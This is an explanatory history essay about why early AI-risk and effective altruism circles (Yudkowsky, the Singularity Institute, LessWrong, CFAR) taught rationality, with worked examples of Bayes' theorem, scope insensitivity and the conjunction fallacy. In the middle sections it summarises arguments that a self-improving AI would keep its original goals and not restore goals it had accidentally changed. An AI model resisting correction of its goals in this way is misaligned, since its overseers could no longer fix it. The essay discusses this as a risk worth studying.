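# Why the early AI-risk and effective altruism communities set out to teach rationality

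## The groups, the blogs and the basic ideas, 2000 to 2012

The rationality community is a loose network of readers, writers and local meetup groups that grew up in the late 2000s around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members tried to use cognitive psychology and probability theory to reason better in ordinary life. Many also expected machines to overtake human intelligence, and feared the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on the two blogs, worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that existed because of that prospect.

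Effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, got its name only around the end of 2011. Part of the movement grew out of the same readership. Oddly, between 2006 and 2012, people who thought that artificial intelligence could end the human race put much of their effort into essays, exercises and camps on how to think.

### A mailing list and an institute

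In early 2000 Yudkowsky, then twenty years old, started a mailing list called SL4, for "Shock Level Four". The name came from his scale of how much future a person can contemplate calmly. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, presented the scale to its readers in *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* and suggested that you have probably found your level when the lower ones seem boring and the higher ones look flaky. Level Four, the highest, covered minds far beyond human ones. People on the list discussed superintelligent AI and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to surpass human biological limits. They had little interest in arguing for either from scratch. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, his notice for the list's first live chat in February 2002, Yudkowsky wrote that SL4 preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics".

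Sources disagree about when the list began. Deku-shrub, Worley and colleagues, in *History of Less Wrong*, a community wiki page last edited in 2021, put both the list and its chat channel "around 2001". For the list that is too late. In the *Timeline of the rationality community*, first compiled by Issa Rice, the first email has the date 6 February 2000, and the surviving archive fits. A message that Greg A (2000) sent to the list on 2 April 2000 includes an earlier one of 12 March. (The earlier message passed on a newspaper story about Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who thought new technologies might cause "something like extinction" within two generations. The list's subject matter was there from the start.)

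Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. On their tax filing, the founders wrote that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". At first they mostly wanted such a machine to be built sooner. Some time between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and the institute's emphasis shifted to the dangers of AI. On his personal website, he now asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

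The Institute feared AI because a machine able to rewrite itself might improve very fast, which the statistician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion", and nothing guaranteed that its goals would be safe for people. It used "Friendly AI" to mean a very capable AI whose goals are reliably good for people. Yudkowsky described this as "goal architectures for benevolence" in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, an announcement carried by the Foresight Institute.

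In 2002 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about existential risks, meaning risks that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. An unfriendly superintelligence is one candidate, along with engineered pandemics and nuclear war. By 2010 the Institute had also broadened its statement of purpose well beyond building one machine, adding a clause about improving "the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances".

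### Bayes' theorem

Yudkowsky was writing about reasoning well before either blog existed. He published "An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning" in 2003, "A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation" in January 2005 and "Twelve Virtues of Rationality" in 2006. The 2003 essay is the most useful of the three for understanding the blogs, because people there later took its content for granted and used "Bayesian" almost as a synonym for "reasonable".

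Bayes' theorem is a rule for changing your mind by the right amount. Start with a hypothesis H and how probable you think it is, the "prior". Then some evidence E turns up. The new probability is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(E | H) is the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the chance of seeing it at all, whether the hypothesis is true or false.

As an example, Yudkowsky asks how likely a woman is to have breast cancer if her routine mammogram comes back positive. One percent of the women screened have breast cancer. The test catches 80% of the cancers, but it also comes back positive for 9.6% of the women without cancer.

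Most people's guess lands somewhere near 80%. Yudkowsky reports in the essay that most doctors answer between 70% and 80%, and that only around 15% of them get it right. Counting heads makes the answer plain. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. The other 9,900 do not have cancer, but 9.6% of them, about 950, test positive anyway. So there are roughly 1,030 positive results, and only 80 of them come from women with cancer:

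(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 7.8%

The usual mistake is to forget the prior, which here is the low rate of cancer among these women. Because there are many more healthy women than sick ones, false alarms far outnumber true ones.

The test is still informative. A positive result is 80/9.6, or about 8.3, times as likely from a woman with cancer as from one without, and it raised her probability from 1% to 7.8%. A second positive result, from a test whose errors were independent of the first one's, would multiply the odds by 8.3 again and raise her probability to about 41%. A single negative result would have lowered it from 1% to about 0.2%. By Bayesian reasoning, the community meant holding beliefs as probabilities and changing them only as much as each piece of evidence justifies. Hardly anyone does these calculations in daily life, but the community hoped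 that knowing how they work would help.

Psychologists disagreed about what the doctors' failure proved. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed in 1995 that when they gave people problems like this one as counts (80 out of 100, 950 out of 9,900) rather than percentages, the share of correct answers rose from about one in six to nearly half. They argued that the format had caused much of the trouble, though about half the answers were still wrong when the problems used counts.

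### Overcoming Bias

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started Overcoming Bias in November 2006. The first post seems to date from the 20th. Yudkowsky sometimes gets the credit, and the MIRI timeline names him as founder in one row and Hanson in another, but LessWrong's original About page says Yudkowsky began blogging on Overcoming Bias under Hanson's "chief editorship".

Overcoming Bias was a group blog hosted by Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. An early version of the site listed 21 contributors, including Bostrom, the economist Justin Wolfers, the philosopher Michael Huemer and the programmer Hal Finney. Several were already well known among transhumanists, and on 23 November 2006 a blogger noted the launch in a post titled *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases*. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky came to write most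 of the blog, and by late 2008 a reader called it the "Robin and Eliezer show", with occasional guests.

The bias in the name is cognitive bias, which one of those readers, nameandnature (2008), explained to friends as "the psychological term for systematic mistakes human minds tend to make". Systematic mistakes push most people the same way, so they do not cancel out across a crowd or over a lifetime as random ones tend to.

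By the mid-2000s psychologists had been cataloguing these errors for more than thirty years, and Daniel Kahneman had shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics for work he did largely with Amos Tversky. In one simple experiment, published in 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65. The wheel carried no information about the United Nations but still influenced their answers, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

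In another, from 1983, they described a woman named Linda, outspoken and concerned with social justice, and asked whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they felt 98% sure contained the true figure, but the figure fell outside more than 40% of the time.

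In 2002 Emily Pronin and two colleagues reported that people who read descriptions of cognitive biases tend to rate themselves as less prone to them than the average person. Hanson built his launch statement around this difficulty. He wrote that we lean toward overconfidence and wishful thinking and, worse, tend to believe we have noticed and corrected for the problem when we have not. He proposed that people spend a bit less effort on each particular topic and a bit more on the general question of how to be less biased. His suggested discussion topics included statistical tools, aids for gathering data, and "social institutions which may discourage bias".

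The posts themselves covered a wider range of subjects. The LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* page lists the usual topics as various kinds of psychology, microeconomics, statistics and decision theory, with "even a bit of Artificial Intelligence now and then". AI got more attention in November and December 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length over whether a single AI could race ahead of the rest of the world in a short time. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected slower growth spread over many parties. They ran the blog together despite disagreeing about the Singularity Institute's central concern.

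Most of the essays now known as the Sequences also first appeared on Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky wrote them between 2006 and 2009, posting daily for long stretches and linking each piece back to earlier ones, so that a newcomer had to read them in order. They cover reasoning, science, ethics and AI. He has said he wrote much faster in a blog format than in a formal one.

### LessWrong

By November 2008 Yudkowsky wanted to slow down, and he asked readers what should become of the blog. Their replies, under the post *Whither OB*, are a fair sample of what readers thought they were part of. Many could not keep up with the pace and wanted only that to change. Others feared that a site open to everyone would decay into mob rule. One reader wanted people to trade "rationality exercises" and develop part of a curriculum for a "rationality dojo". Another took evidence-based medicine as a model and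 suggested "Evidence Based Everything", an organisation to press governments and companies to reason better. Readers could want these things without being concerned about AI.

Yudkowsky chose the open site. In late January 2009 he told readers that it needed one or two more weeks of work, and that editors would promote its best posts to Overcoming Bias, which would act as its front page. The work took longer, and the two sites separated instead, with Overcoming Bias becoming Hanson's personal blog.

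Reference works date LessWrong's founding to February 2009 (Deku-shrub and colleagues) or early March (the EA Forum's entry on the site). Both dates are defensible because the site opened in stages. The index on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the site, lists "About Less Wrong" under 23 February. Yudkowsky announced the beta version in *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story… at Less Wrong*, which GreaterWrong timestamps at 04:06 UTC on 27 February. Rice's timeline gives 26 February, which it still was in California. At first, only administrators could post. On 5 March, Yudkowsky announced in *Posting now enabled on Less Wrong* that anyone whose comments had earned at least 20 upvotes could post too.

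Yudkowsky also made a joke in the beta announcement that summed up his intellectual influences. He asked readers how they had become rationalists and claimed that as a child he had dug up a silver amulet inscribed with Bayes's theorem, worn it to bed, and dreamed of a woman in white holding *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, the 1982 collection that Kahneman, Tversky and Paul Slovic edited.

The About page indicates what "rationality" meant when it says psychologists had learned about the ways people succeed or fail "to obtain the truth, or fulfill our goals". (The surviving page is a later edit, but a blog post titled *Less wrong* copied the same words while the site was in beta, so they are original.) Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs that match the world, and instrumental rationality is choosing actions that achieve one's goals. The woman with the positive mammogram is epistemically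 rational if she puts her chance of cancer at about 8%, and instrumentally rational if she then bases her decision about a biopsy on that number and what she stands to lose. This usage has little to do with rationalism in philosophy, the doctrine that reason gives us knowledge without help from experience, since LessWrong's readers relied heavily on experiments.

The two kinds of rationality, believing what is true and achieving one's goals, usually go together, because false beliefs lead to bad decisions. But they can conflict, and contributors were arguing about this within days of the launch. In "The Costs of Rationality", dated 3 March 2009, Hanson warned that seriously trying to believe the truth can interfere with much of ordinary life, and asked readers whether they were willing to accept that. In the same week, Yudkowsky wrote about a woman who seemed not to believe in God but sincerely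 thought she had talked herself into believing, and who probably got most of the comfort of belief anyway.

### From posts to camps

Readers could now contribute their own writing, and they began to meet. LessWrong grew for several years, and Deku-shrub and colleagues place its peak of activity in 2011 to 2013. Some of the growth came from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel that Yudkowsky began to publish in February 2010. Its hero applies the scientific method to magic.

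Meanwhile, the Singularity Institute tried teaching rationality in person, running a short "minicamp" and a longer "boot camp" in the summer of 2011. That July, organisers filed the papers for a new nonprofit to take over the teaching. For most of a year it had no proper name, and people called it "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org". The Singularity Institute announced the name Center for Applied Rationality, or CFAR, in a progress report on 8 May 2012. Its founders were Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch. Salamon had been involved early on, and co-wrote one of the first posts on LessWrong, about what the equivalent of hand-washing would be for ideas.

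### The charity evaluators and the pledgers

Over the same years other people were asking how to give money away well, mostly without reference to AI. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left a hedge fund and in 2007 set up GiveWell, which looks for charities that can show strong results for each dollar. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the organisations they think do the most good. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do the most good with their careers and is named after roughly the number of hours a career lasts. Felicifia was a small, argumentative online forum for utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Its regulars discussed charity, animal suffering and the far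 future.

Before about 2011 nobody called these groups one movement. They had different founders and audiences, and GiveWell's evaluators worked on questions that had little to do with superintelligence. The evaluators did know about the Singularity Institute, and in February 2011 GiveWell's Karnofsky questioned its staff about their strategy and priorities. A transcript came out at the end of April. Late that year members of Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours chose the name Centre for Effective Altruism for the charity that would house both organizations.

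## The Singularity Institute's reason for teaching rationality

In 2011 the mathematician John Baez interviewed Yudkowsky for his website. Baez had thought Yudkowsky's main concern was artificial intelligence, but Yudkowsky now seemed to be gathering people who wanted to become more rational, so Baez asked what his goals were.

Yudkowsky replied that his long-term goals had not changed. He wanted intelligent life from Earth to survive, thrive and keep its values, and he still thought self-improving AI was the best means. But he had spent years trying to recruit people to the project, which he compared to banging his head on a wall, and had so little success that he decided to go back and explain the basics. He said AI research could not compete with a "Society for Treating Rare Diseases in Cute Kittens" unless the audience understood a few ideas from psychology and economics. One was marginal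 expected utility, roughly the good that one more dollar or hour can be expected to do. Since he had started explaining such ideas, the Singularity Institute had been growing faster and attracting more interesting people.

He also told Baez that he would next write a book on rationality, spend at least a year on mathematics, and then return to the theory of self-modifying AI "and never look back". So in 2011, at least, he described the teaching as a long detour on the way to AI, though he had given broader reasons in 2009. He offered no figures for the faster growth, and the Institute had started annual conferences in the same years, so the essays may not have caused all of it.

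Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The case for worrying about AI involves enormous stakes, an event that has never happened, and a long argument.
2. People judge badly in exactly these conditions.
3. So putting the case to them directly mostly fails, and stressing how much is at stake doesn't help.
4. So teach them to reason first, and make the case afterwards.

### A long argument about something new

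The argument Yudkowsky sketched for Baez is an example of what newcomers had to follow. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and physics seems to allow a mind that runs a million times faster than a brain. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Evolution also probably didn't find the best design for intelligence on its first try. So minds far more capable than ours are possible.

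If you offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because at present he doesn't want people to die. In the same way, a machine able to rewrite itself would try to keep whatever goals it started with. Human minds are a tiny fraction of possible minds, and only a few of the others would have goals we would welcome. Somebody therefore had to work out how to give a self-improving machine good goals, and hardly anyone was trying.

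A listener can object at every step. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not turn the Gandhi step into a formal proof, because the existing mathematics of rational choice breaks down when an agent modifies the part of itself that does the modifying. To take the conclusion seriously, a listener has to judge several unfamiliar claims, combine them, and then act on the result without having seen an example.

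Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006) had already collected the experiments behind step 2. He wrote it and a separate chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published in 2008. When he circulated drafts of the two chapters in June 2006, he advised anyone planning to read both to start with the one on biases. This advice is a small example of step 4, and it is better evidence of his thinking at the time than his recollections five years later.

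Yudkowsky drew on studies of floods to explain how people judge the risk of events that have never happened. People on flood plains often refuse flood insurance even when governments subsidise it heavily, and they seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. He suggested that people similarly underestimate the risk of extinction because nobody remembers one. People do remember films, and he complained that journalists writing about AI cited the Terminator movies as if they were documentaries.

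But memorable examples can also make people worry too much. One study in the same chapter found that people greatly overestimate how often rare causes of death occur, and that they thought accidents killed as many people as disease, which actually killed about 16 times as many. A robot uprising is very memorable, so it isn't obvious whether this bias makes people worry too much or too little about AI.

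### Scope insensitivity

The psychology helps Yudkowsky's case most on the question of stakes. Migrating birds die in uncovered oil ponds, which they mistake for water, and nets over the ponds would save them. In a study published in 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups of people how large a tax increase they would accept to pay for the nets. The first group heard that 2,000 birds died this way each year, the second 20,000, and the third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The first group was offering about four cents a bird, and the third less than a twentieth of a cent.

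Psychologists call this scope insensitivity, or scope neglect. Kahneman and colleagues suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, however many birds the question mentions, and that the feeling this produces determines how much they would pay.

People do something similar with human lives. In the printed chapter, Yudkowsky (2008) cited a survey by Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell about chlorinated drinking water. Raising the stated risk about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per thousand people, only quadrupled the amount people would pay to remove it, from $3.78 to $15.23. Yudkowsky wrote that when a possible disaster grows from ten million deaths to a hundred million, the change just adds "one more zero on paper for our eyes to glaze over" and does not make us ten times as determined to stop it.

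The case for working on AI risk depends on the multiplication that these people skipped. If a piece of research lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save 6,000 lives on average, given Yudkowsky's figure of six billion people alive and not counting anyone who might be born later. Yet most people care about a sick kitten and feel nothing about a one-in-a-million change in risk. This is the point of the remark to Baez.

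Economists have disagreed about how general the effect is. Carson, who worked on the drinking-water survey, argued in 1997 that people in well-run surveys are usually willing to pay more for a larger benefit. But the argument about AI requires valuing benefits close to in proportion to their size, which is very different from paying somewhat more. It also depends on the one-in-a-million figure, and being careful about scope can't show whether that figure is right.

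### The conjunction fallacy

Long arguments can mislead because added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. The usual example is Linda the feminist bank teller, but Yudkowsky also described a version in which people bet for money. Tversky and Kahneman told 125 students about a die with four green faces and two red ones. The students picked one of three sequences and would win $25 if it appeared anywhere in 20 rolls. Of the students, 65% picked GRGRRR over RGRRR and the third option, even though GRGRRR contains RGRRR and is therefore less likely to appear.

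That second sequence is just the first with a green in front, so it can never turn up without the first turning up as well. For rolls starting at any given point, the chances are

P(RGRRR) = 1/3 × 2/3 × (1/3)³ = 2/243 ≈ 0.82%

P(GRGRRR) = 2/3 × 2/243 = 4/729 ≈ 0.55%

The extra green makes the sequence look more typical of a mostly green die, and makes it a third less likely.

Professionals do this too. At a congress on forecasting, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of analysts how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the two countries would break off relations and Russia would invade Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities.

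Yudkowsky thought this fallacy made people feel too safe. He gave the example of a plan in which a UN commission develops nanotechnology first and stops it from spreading until somebody builds a shield that works against every possible attack. The plan sounds reassuring because it is so specific, but it fails if any one part fails. Extinction, by contrast, could happen in many ways, and people underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. With seven independent dangers of 10% each, that chance is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

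A sceptic can do the same arithmetic on the argument about AI. If it has five steps, and you give each one an 80% chance given the steps before it, the whole argument has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of being right. That is much lower than it probably felt as you read the argument, but a one-in-three chance of losing everything doesn't settle the matter in the sceptic's favour. The estimate also depends heavily on whether you count the steps needed for a disaster or the steps needed to avoid one, and you can't work out which to count just from knowing about the fallacy.

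### Raising the alarm

Yudkowsky argued from experiments that telling people the survival of the species was at stake would probably not make them think better. Paying people to get the right answer usually fails to remove a bias, even when researchers offer the equivalent of three months' salary, as Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata did in China. People in these experiments "make mistakes because they don't know how to do better", and offering them more money doesn't teach them how.

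People are also less likely to respond to an alarm when those around them seem calm. Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep in under a door while people sat waiting. When people were alone, 75% reported it. When three unsuspecting people sat together, someone reported it 38% of the time, and a person sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time. People kept glancing at the others, who were also trying to look calm. Yudkowsky saw the same thing when people asked him why, if some risk to humanity was real, more people weren't doing something about it. It is a good comparison, although people would also be calm if there were no danger.

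There is decent support for the idea that shouting doesn't work, but the chapter offers much less evidence that lessons do. In one experiment, Alpert and Raiffa explained overconfidence to people at length and showed them their scores. The true answer fell outside people's 98% ranges 34% of the time before this training and 19% of the time afterwards. It should have done so 2% of the time. In another experiment, mock jurors who knew that a flood had happened were too ready to say that the city should have foreseen it. Telling them to guard against hindsight changed the share who found the city negligent from 57% to 56%.

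### Biases as ammunition

Yudkowsky also warned that learning about biases could make a person worse at reasoning. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students worked harder to refute arguments they disliked, and those who knew the most about politics were the most prone to this because they had more knowledge to use against those arguments. Yudkowsky told his readers that if they learned about a new bias and looked for it only in people who disagreed with them, they would change their minds more slowly than before, and whoever taught them would have done them harm. He said he avoided bringing up research on overconfidence unless he had already talked about confirmation bias, so that he could include this warning.

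People arguing about AI can accuse each other of bias without saying anything about machines. Someone who is worried can say that the doubters suffer from scope insensitivity, and the doubters can say that the worried person has fallen for a detailed story and watched too many films. Yudkowsky's rule was to show where the other person had the facts wrong before discussing their psychology, and to leave the psychology alone if the facts were right. In one of his examples, the journalist Joel Garreau seemed to regard a slow rise in machine intelligence as a more mature idea than a sudden one. Yudkowsky objected that the speed was a technical question that psychology could not answer.

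The remark about kittens does not follow this rule very well. Yudkowsky told Baez that people needed the psychology "so they can see why the intuitively more appealing option is the wrong one". He assumed the option was wrong and explained why people liked it.

Some readers valued the chapter simply as psychology. In *Heuristics and Biases* (2007), Ben Casnocha, a young entrepreneur and friend of Yudkowsky's, called it the best discussion of the subject he had read and recommended it to anyone who wanted to understand common errors in reasoning.

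### The people who would build it

The Institute also wanted the much smaller group of people who would design a Friendly AI to reason well. In most sciences, a careless theorist can try again after an experiment fails, but with self-improving AI there may be no second try. Yudkowsky told Baez that a machine could recover from most mistakes about the outside world, but if it accidentally changed its own goals, it would not try to change them back. The designers would have to catch that kind of error by thinking, before they switched anything on.

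Expertise alone didn't seem enough. In the chapter on biases, Yudkowsky recalled that Enrico Fermi said "Nuts!" when he heard Leo Szilard's idea that a fission chain reaction could power a bomb. In 1954 the physicists behind the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction in lithium-7. Yudkowsky wanted people who knew both the physics and the history of such mistakes. "There should be a curriculum for people like ourselves," he wrote, and he complained that he had found the research on biases only by accident.

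His main example of a clever person going wrong was himself. He had once put a 90% chance on AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018, and by 2006 he called this "complete gibberish". (What embarrassed him was the precision. He couldn't say where the numbers had come from.)

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, a post from September 2008, he took apart an argument that he had made in 1997 for building a superintelligence as fast as possible. Let p be the probability that life has some meaning. If it has none, he had reasoned, then no outcome is better than any other, so

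value of building − value of not building = p × (difference if life has meaning) + (1 − p) × 0

The last term is zero, so he could ignore it and act as if life had a meaning. He reasoned that humans had failed to find that meaning but a superintelligence could, so people should build one. The algebra is correct, but he never examined the remaining term closely. He assumed that any mind able to work out what was right would necessarily do it, which would make a superintelligence safe automatically.

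Yudkowsky wrote that he was good at refuting other people's arguments and would have found the flaw in his own if he had examined it the same way, but that this was "before I'd heard of Kahneman". He called his posts on Overcoming Bias the letter he wished he could have sent to his younger self. When he was younger, he was in a hurry to bring about the Singularity, and in *The Plan to Singularity*, last modified in April 2001, he still wished his readers a "Singularity-promoting read".

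Yudkowsky changed his mind in late 2002, according to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, which he posted on 30 September 2008. He looked back at his old proposals and saw what they would have done if anyone had managed to carry them out. Until then he had believed that the future could not really go wrong as long as people reached superintelligence. He now realized that a project could follow the rules of science, mean well, be the best in the field, and still get everyone killed. He decided to stop and admit that he didn't know how to build a safe AI. This hurt his standing with other AI researchers, who respected people who had code, or who said they would have it once somebody paid them. "And that was when my training as a rationalist began," he wrote.

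Yudkowsky became worried about AI through what he called an insight into optimization, and took up rationality afterwards. His story therefore explains very well why he thought AI researchers needed the training. It is weaker evidence that training makes people worry about AI, since his worry came before most of his training. He also wrote the story from memory about six years later, and said in the other post that he didn't trust his memory of those years.

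Around 2002, the Institute had a recruiting page for would-be programmers of the first self-improving AI. Readers discussing it years later mainly remembered it as discouraging, because it warned that even the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough. By 2009, the Institute was explicitly asking for rationality. *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* proposed projects such as testing rationality lessons and forecasting AI with wide margins of error and "attention to the heuristics and biases literature".

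In December 2009 Anna Salamon, who ran the visiting fellows programme, posted the *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*. She wanted capable people who cared about reducing existential risk and seriously aspired to rationality. When an 18-year-old who had left high school asked in the comments what to learn, she put rationality first, ahead of mathematics, programming and people skills. To help with existential risk, she said, you need to weigh evidence fairly even when it is confusing and you have strong feelings about it, and you need to be able to act on abstract conclusions about the far future, which most people never do. She thought the second ability was dangerous without the first. For someone who is "as bad a thinker as 95% of the population", it may be safer not to act on such conclusions at all. I think most sceptics would find this a better argument than the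 one about kittens, because it holds even if the worry about AI is mistaken.

By June 2012 the Institute had a plan for a whole team. In *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote that the members would have to be "unusually rational", partly to avoid philosophical confusions and partly to work well together. They would also need to be about as good at mathematics as medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematical talent seemed the hardest of these to teach, so he proposed finding the mathematicians first and then training them in AI risk and rationality. Nobody had ever assembled such a team, so there was no way to check whether the more rational candidates would do better work.

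### Careful people who disagreed

Knowing about biases did not necessarily make people worry about AI. Robin Hanson knew the same experiments and had started a blog about them, yet he doubted that a single AI would race ahead. He titled one of his closing posts in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky "What Core Argument?", and the two debated the subject again in 2011, according to their book, which collects the exchange. Hanson did not reject ideas just for being strange, since he agreed with Yudkowsky that people should have themselves frozen at death in the hope of revival. His doubts about AI came from economics and computer science, and the bird study has no bearing on them.

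Yudkowsky told Baez that people needed the basics before they could follow the advanced arguments. Hanson's example is consistent with this, since he followed the arguments. But Yudkowsky also said that people who knew the basics would see which option was wrong, and Hanson knew the basics but did not see it.

Other critics took the danger seriously but disagreed with the Institute about what to do. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, complained in 2003 that the Institute had overlooked the role politics would have to play in making AI safe. His complaint survives in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, where Yudkowsky (2003) quoted and answered it. In *Two draft papers*, written after Yudkowsky had circulated the chapter on biases, Hibbard (2006) was still arguing with him about how to train a safe AI.

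Yudkowsky (2008) described his change of mind in a post titled *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, commented that it was risky to try to solve Friendliness before having a concrete design for an AI, because you would probably miss important things and somebody else would probably finish a powerful AI first. Yudkowsky replied that you can't see what the problem requires until you stop looking at your rivals.

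Another commenter, Phil Goetz, compared the argument to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a tiny chance of infinite reward is enough reason to be a Christian. People who learn to multiply by very large numbers may be easy to exploit for anyone who predicts a large enough disaster. Nick Tarleton answered that Pascal's wager fails because Pascal gave no good reason to think his God more likely than one who rewards unbelievers, and that the case for Friendly AI did not have this flaw. Tarleton seems right about the logic, but his answer makes the case depend entirely on how likely the disaster is, which Hanson disputed.

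A careful person might also decide that nobody can estimate the probability. *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, by a former member, argues that when an estimate is too uncertain, the data support no conclusion. Its remedy is to build models and test them, though there was not much to test in the years around 2008.

The person raising the alarm can also be biased. Woocher (2008), in *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning*, applied the same psychology to predicting wars and pointed out that biases can distort the analyst's judgement as well as the politician's response. Yudkowsky's own record is an example. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that Yudkowsky had made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at every stage of his career, which would include the years after his training began.

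The Institute's 2012 plan had a version of this problem. Muehlhauser wanted team members who were deeply committed to reducing AI risk, so that Google or a hedge fund could not lure them away, along with any dangerous knowledge they had. One commenter on *Building toward a Friendly AI team* replied that a highly rational person would probably think AI risk was the best thing to work on, but would be "pretty uncertain" about it and ready to change their mind. If that's right, asking for deep commitment could have turned away some of the people the Institute most wanted.

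## Rationality as a craft that serves many causes

On LessWrong, Yudkowsky gave a broader reason for teaching rationality. In March and April 2009, just after the site opened, he wrote 31 posts about how rationality might become a craft, with schools, tests and groups that practise together. According to the LessWrong Wiki, these posts were the last sequence in his two years of daily posting. On 26 April he summarised them in a guide called *The Craft and the Community*, which never mentions AI. He described the sequence as "a list of action items and warnings" for people who might later build such a craft. He also worried that it had pushed his readers into "conversation about conversation".

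### The sanity waterline

The first post, *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, appeared on 12 March and started from religion, which Yudkowsky thought false and harmful. He compared religion to a dead canary in a coal mine, because removing the bird doesn't clear the gas that killed it. If religion vanished overnight, people would still have the habits of mind that had let them believe in it.

Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine teaching a class general methods of reasoning, then checking five years later how many students had lost their religion, compared with a control group. The teacher could not mention religion or hint at it. He suggested teaching the rules of probability, the pressure to conform, the difference between a real explanation and a phrase that merely stops people from asking questions, and the difficulty of giving up an old belief. The examples could come from abandoned scientific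 theories or from questioning someone selling snake oil.

Yudkowsky used "sanity waterline" to mean the general level of reasoning in a society. He argued that if it rose far enough, people would give up religion, along with other mistakes that nobody had attacked by name. Teaching reasoning without attacking anyone's beliefs also has a practical advantage, since it gives students nothing to refute.

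Yudkowsky reckoned that a quick introduction to nearly all of this would take one undergraduate course with no prerequisites. Yet some Nobel laureates apparently hadn't learned it, including the chemist Richard Smalley and the game theorist Robert Aumann, both religious. He argued that their colleagues must be missing the basics too, because nobody who publicly argued for Santa Claus could realistically win a Nobel prize.

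Aumann is an awkward example because a course on probability would have taught him very little. In 1976 he proved that two Bayesian reasoners cannot go on disagreeing if they start from the same prior and each knows what the other now believes. Few people understood better how evidence should change a person's beliefs. Yudkowsky's imaginary course did include "self-honesty", which may be closer to what he thought Aumann lacked, but it is much less clear how to teach that in a semester. The experiment also treats losing one's religion as a sign of better reasoning, so no believer would accept the result. Choosing a belief that everyone involved agrees is false would avoid that problem.

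### Why there are no rationality dojos

In his next post, *A Sense That More Is Possible*, Yudkowsky asked why there are schools of martial arts but no "rationality dojos". He had opened his first blog post, *The Martial Art of Rationality*, with the same question. A summary of that first post describes rationality as a martial art of the mind that builds on machinery every human has.

People who weren't interested in rationality often told Yudkowsky that they had known a couple of rational people, who hadn't seemed any happier. He more or less accepted this, but replied that those people, like himself, had received less systematic training in thinking than a first-degree black belt gets in hitting people. He thought he was good at clearing up confused ideas but had only "a casual street-fighter's grasp" of the rest. He doubted that even the people who impressed him knew as much about reasoning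 as a professional nuclear engineer knows about nuclear engineering. Another writer, Daniel Burfoot, had suggested that this lack of training was why intelligence seemed to matter so much to rationality, since the cleverest people do best when everyone has to improvise.

He thought the main thing missing was ambition. Long ago, some people came to believe they could fight far better, so they met, swapped techniques and practised for years. By contrast, self-described rationalists treated rationality as a hobby to talk about at parties, and they were bad at working in groups. They also had no good way to tell whether training had worked, whereas fighters can tell when they have hit someone.

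He wanted somebody to assign half the applicants to one version of a three-month summer programme and half to another, then survey them all five years later. He wasn't satisfied with the usual debiasing experiments, in which students practise something for an hour and take a test two weeks later.

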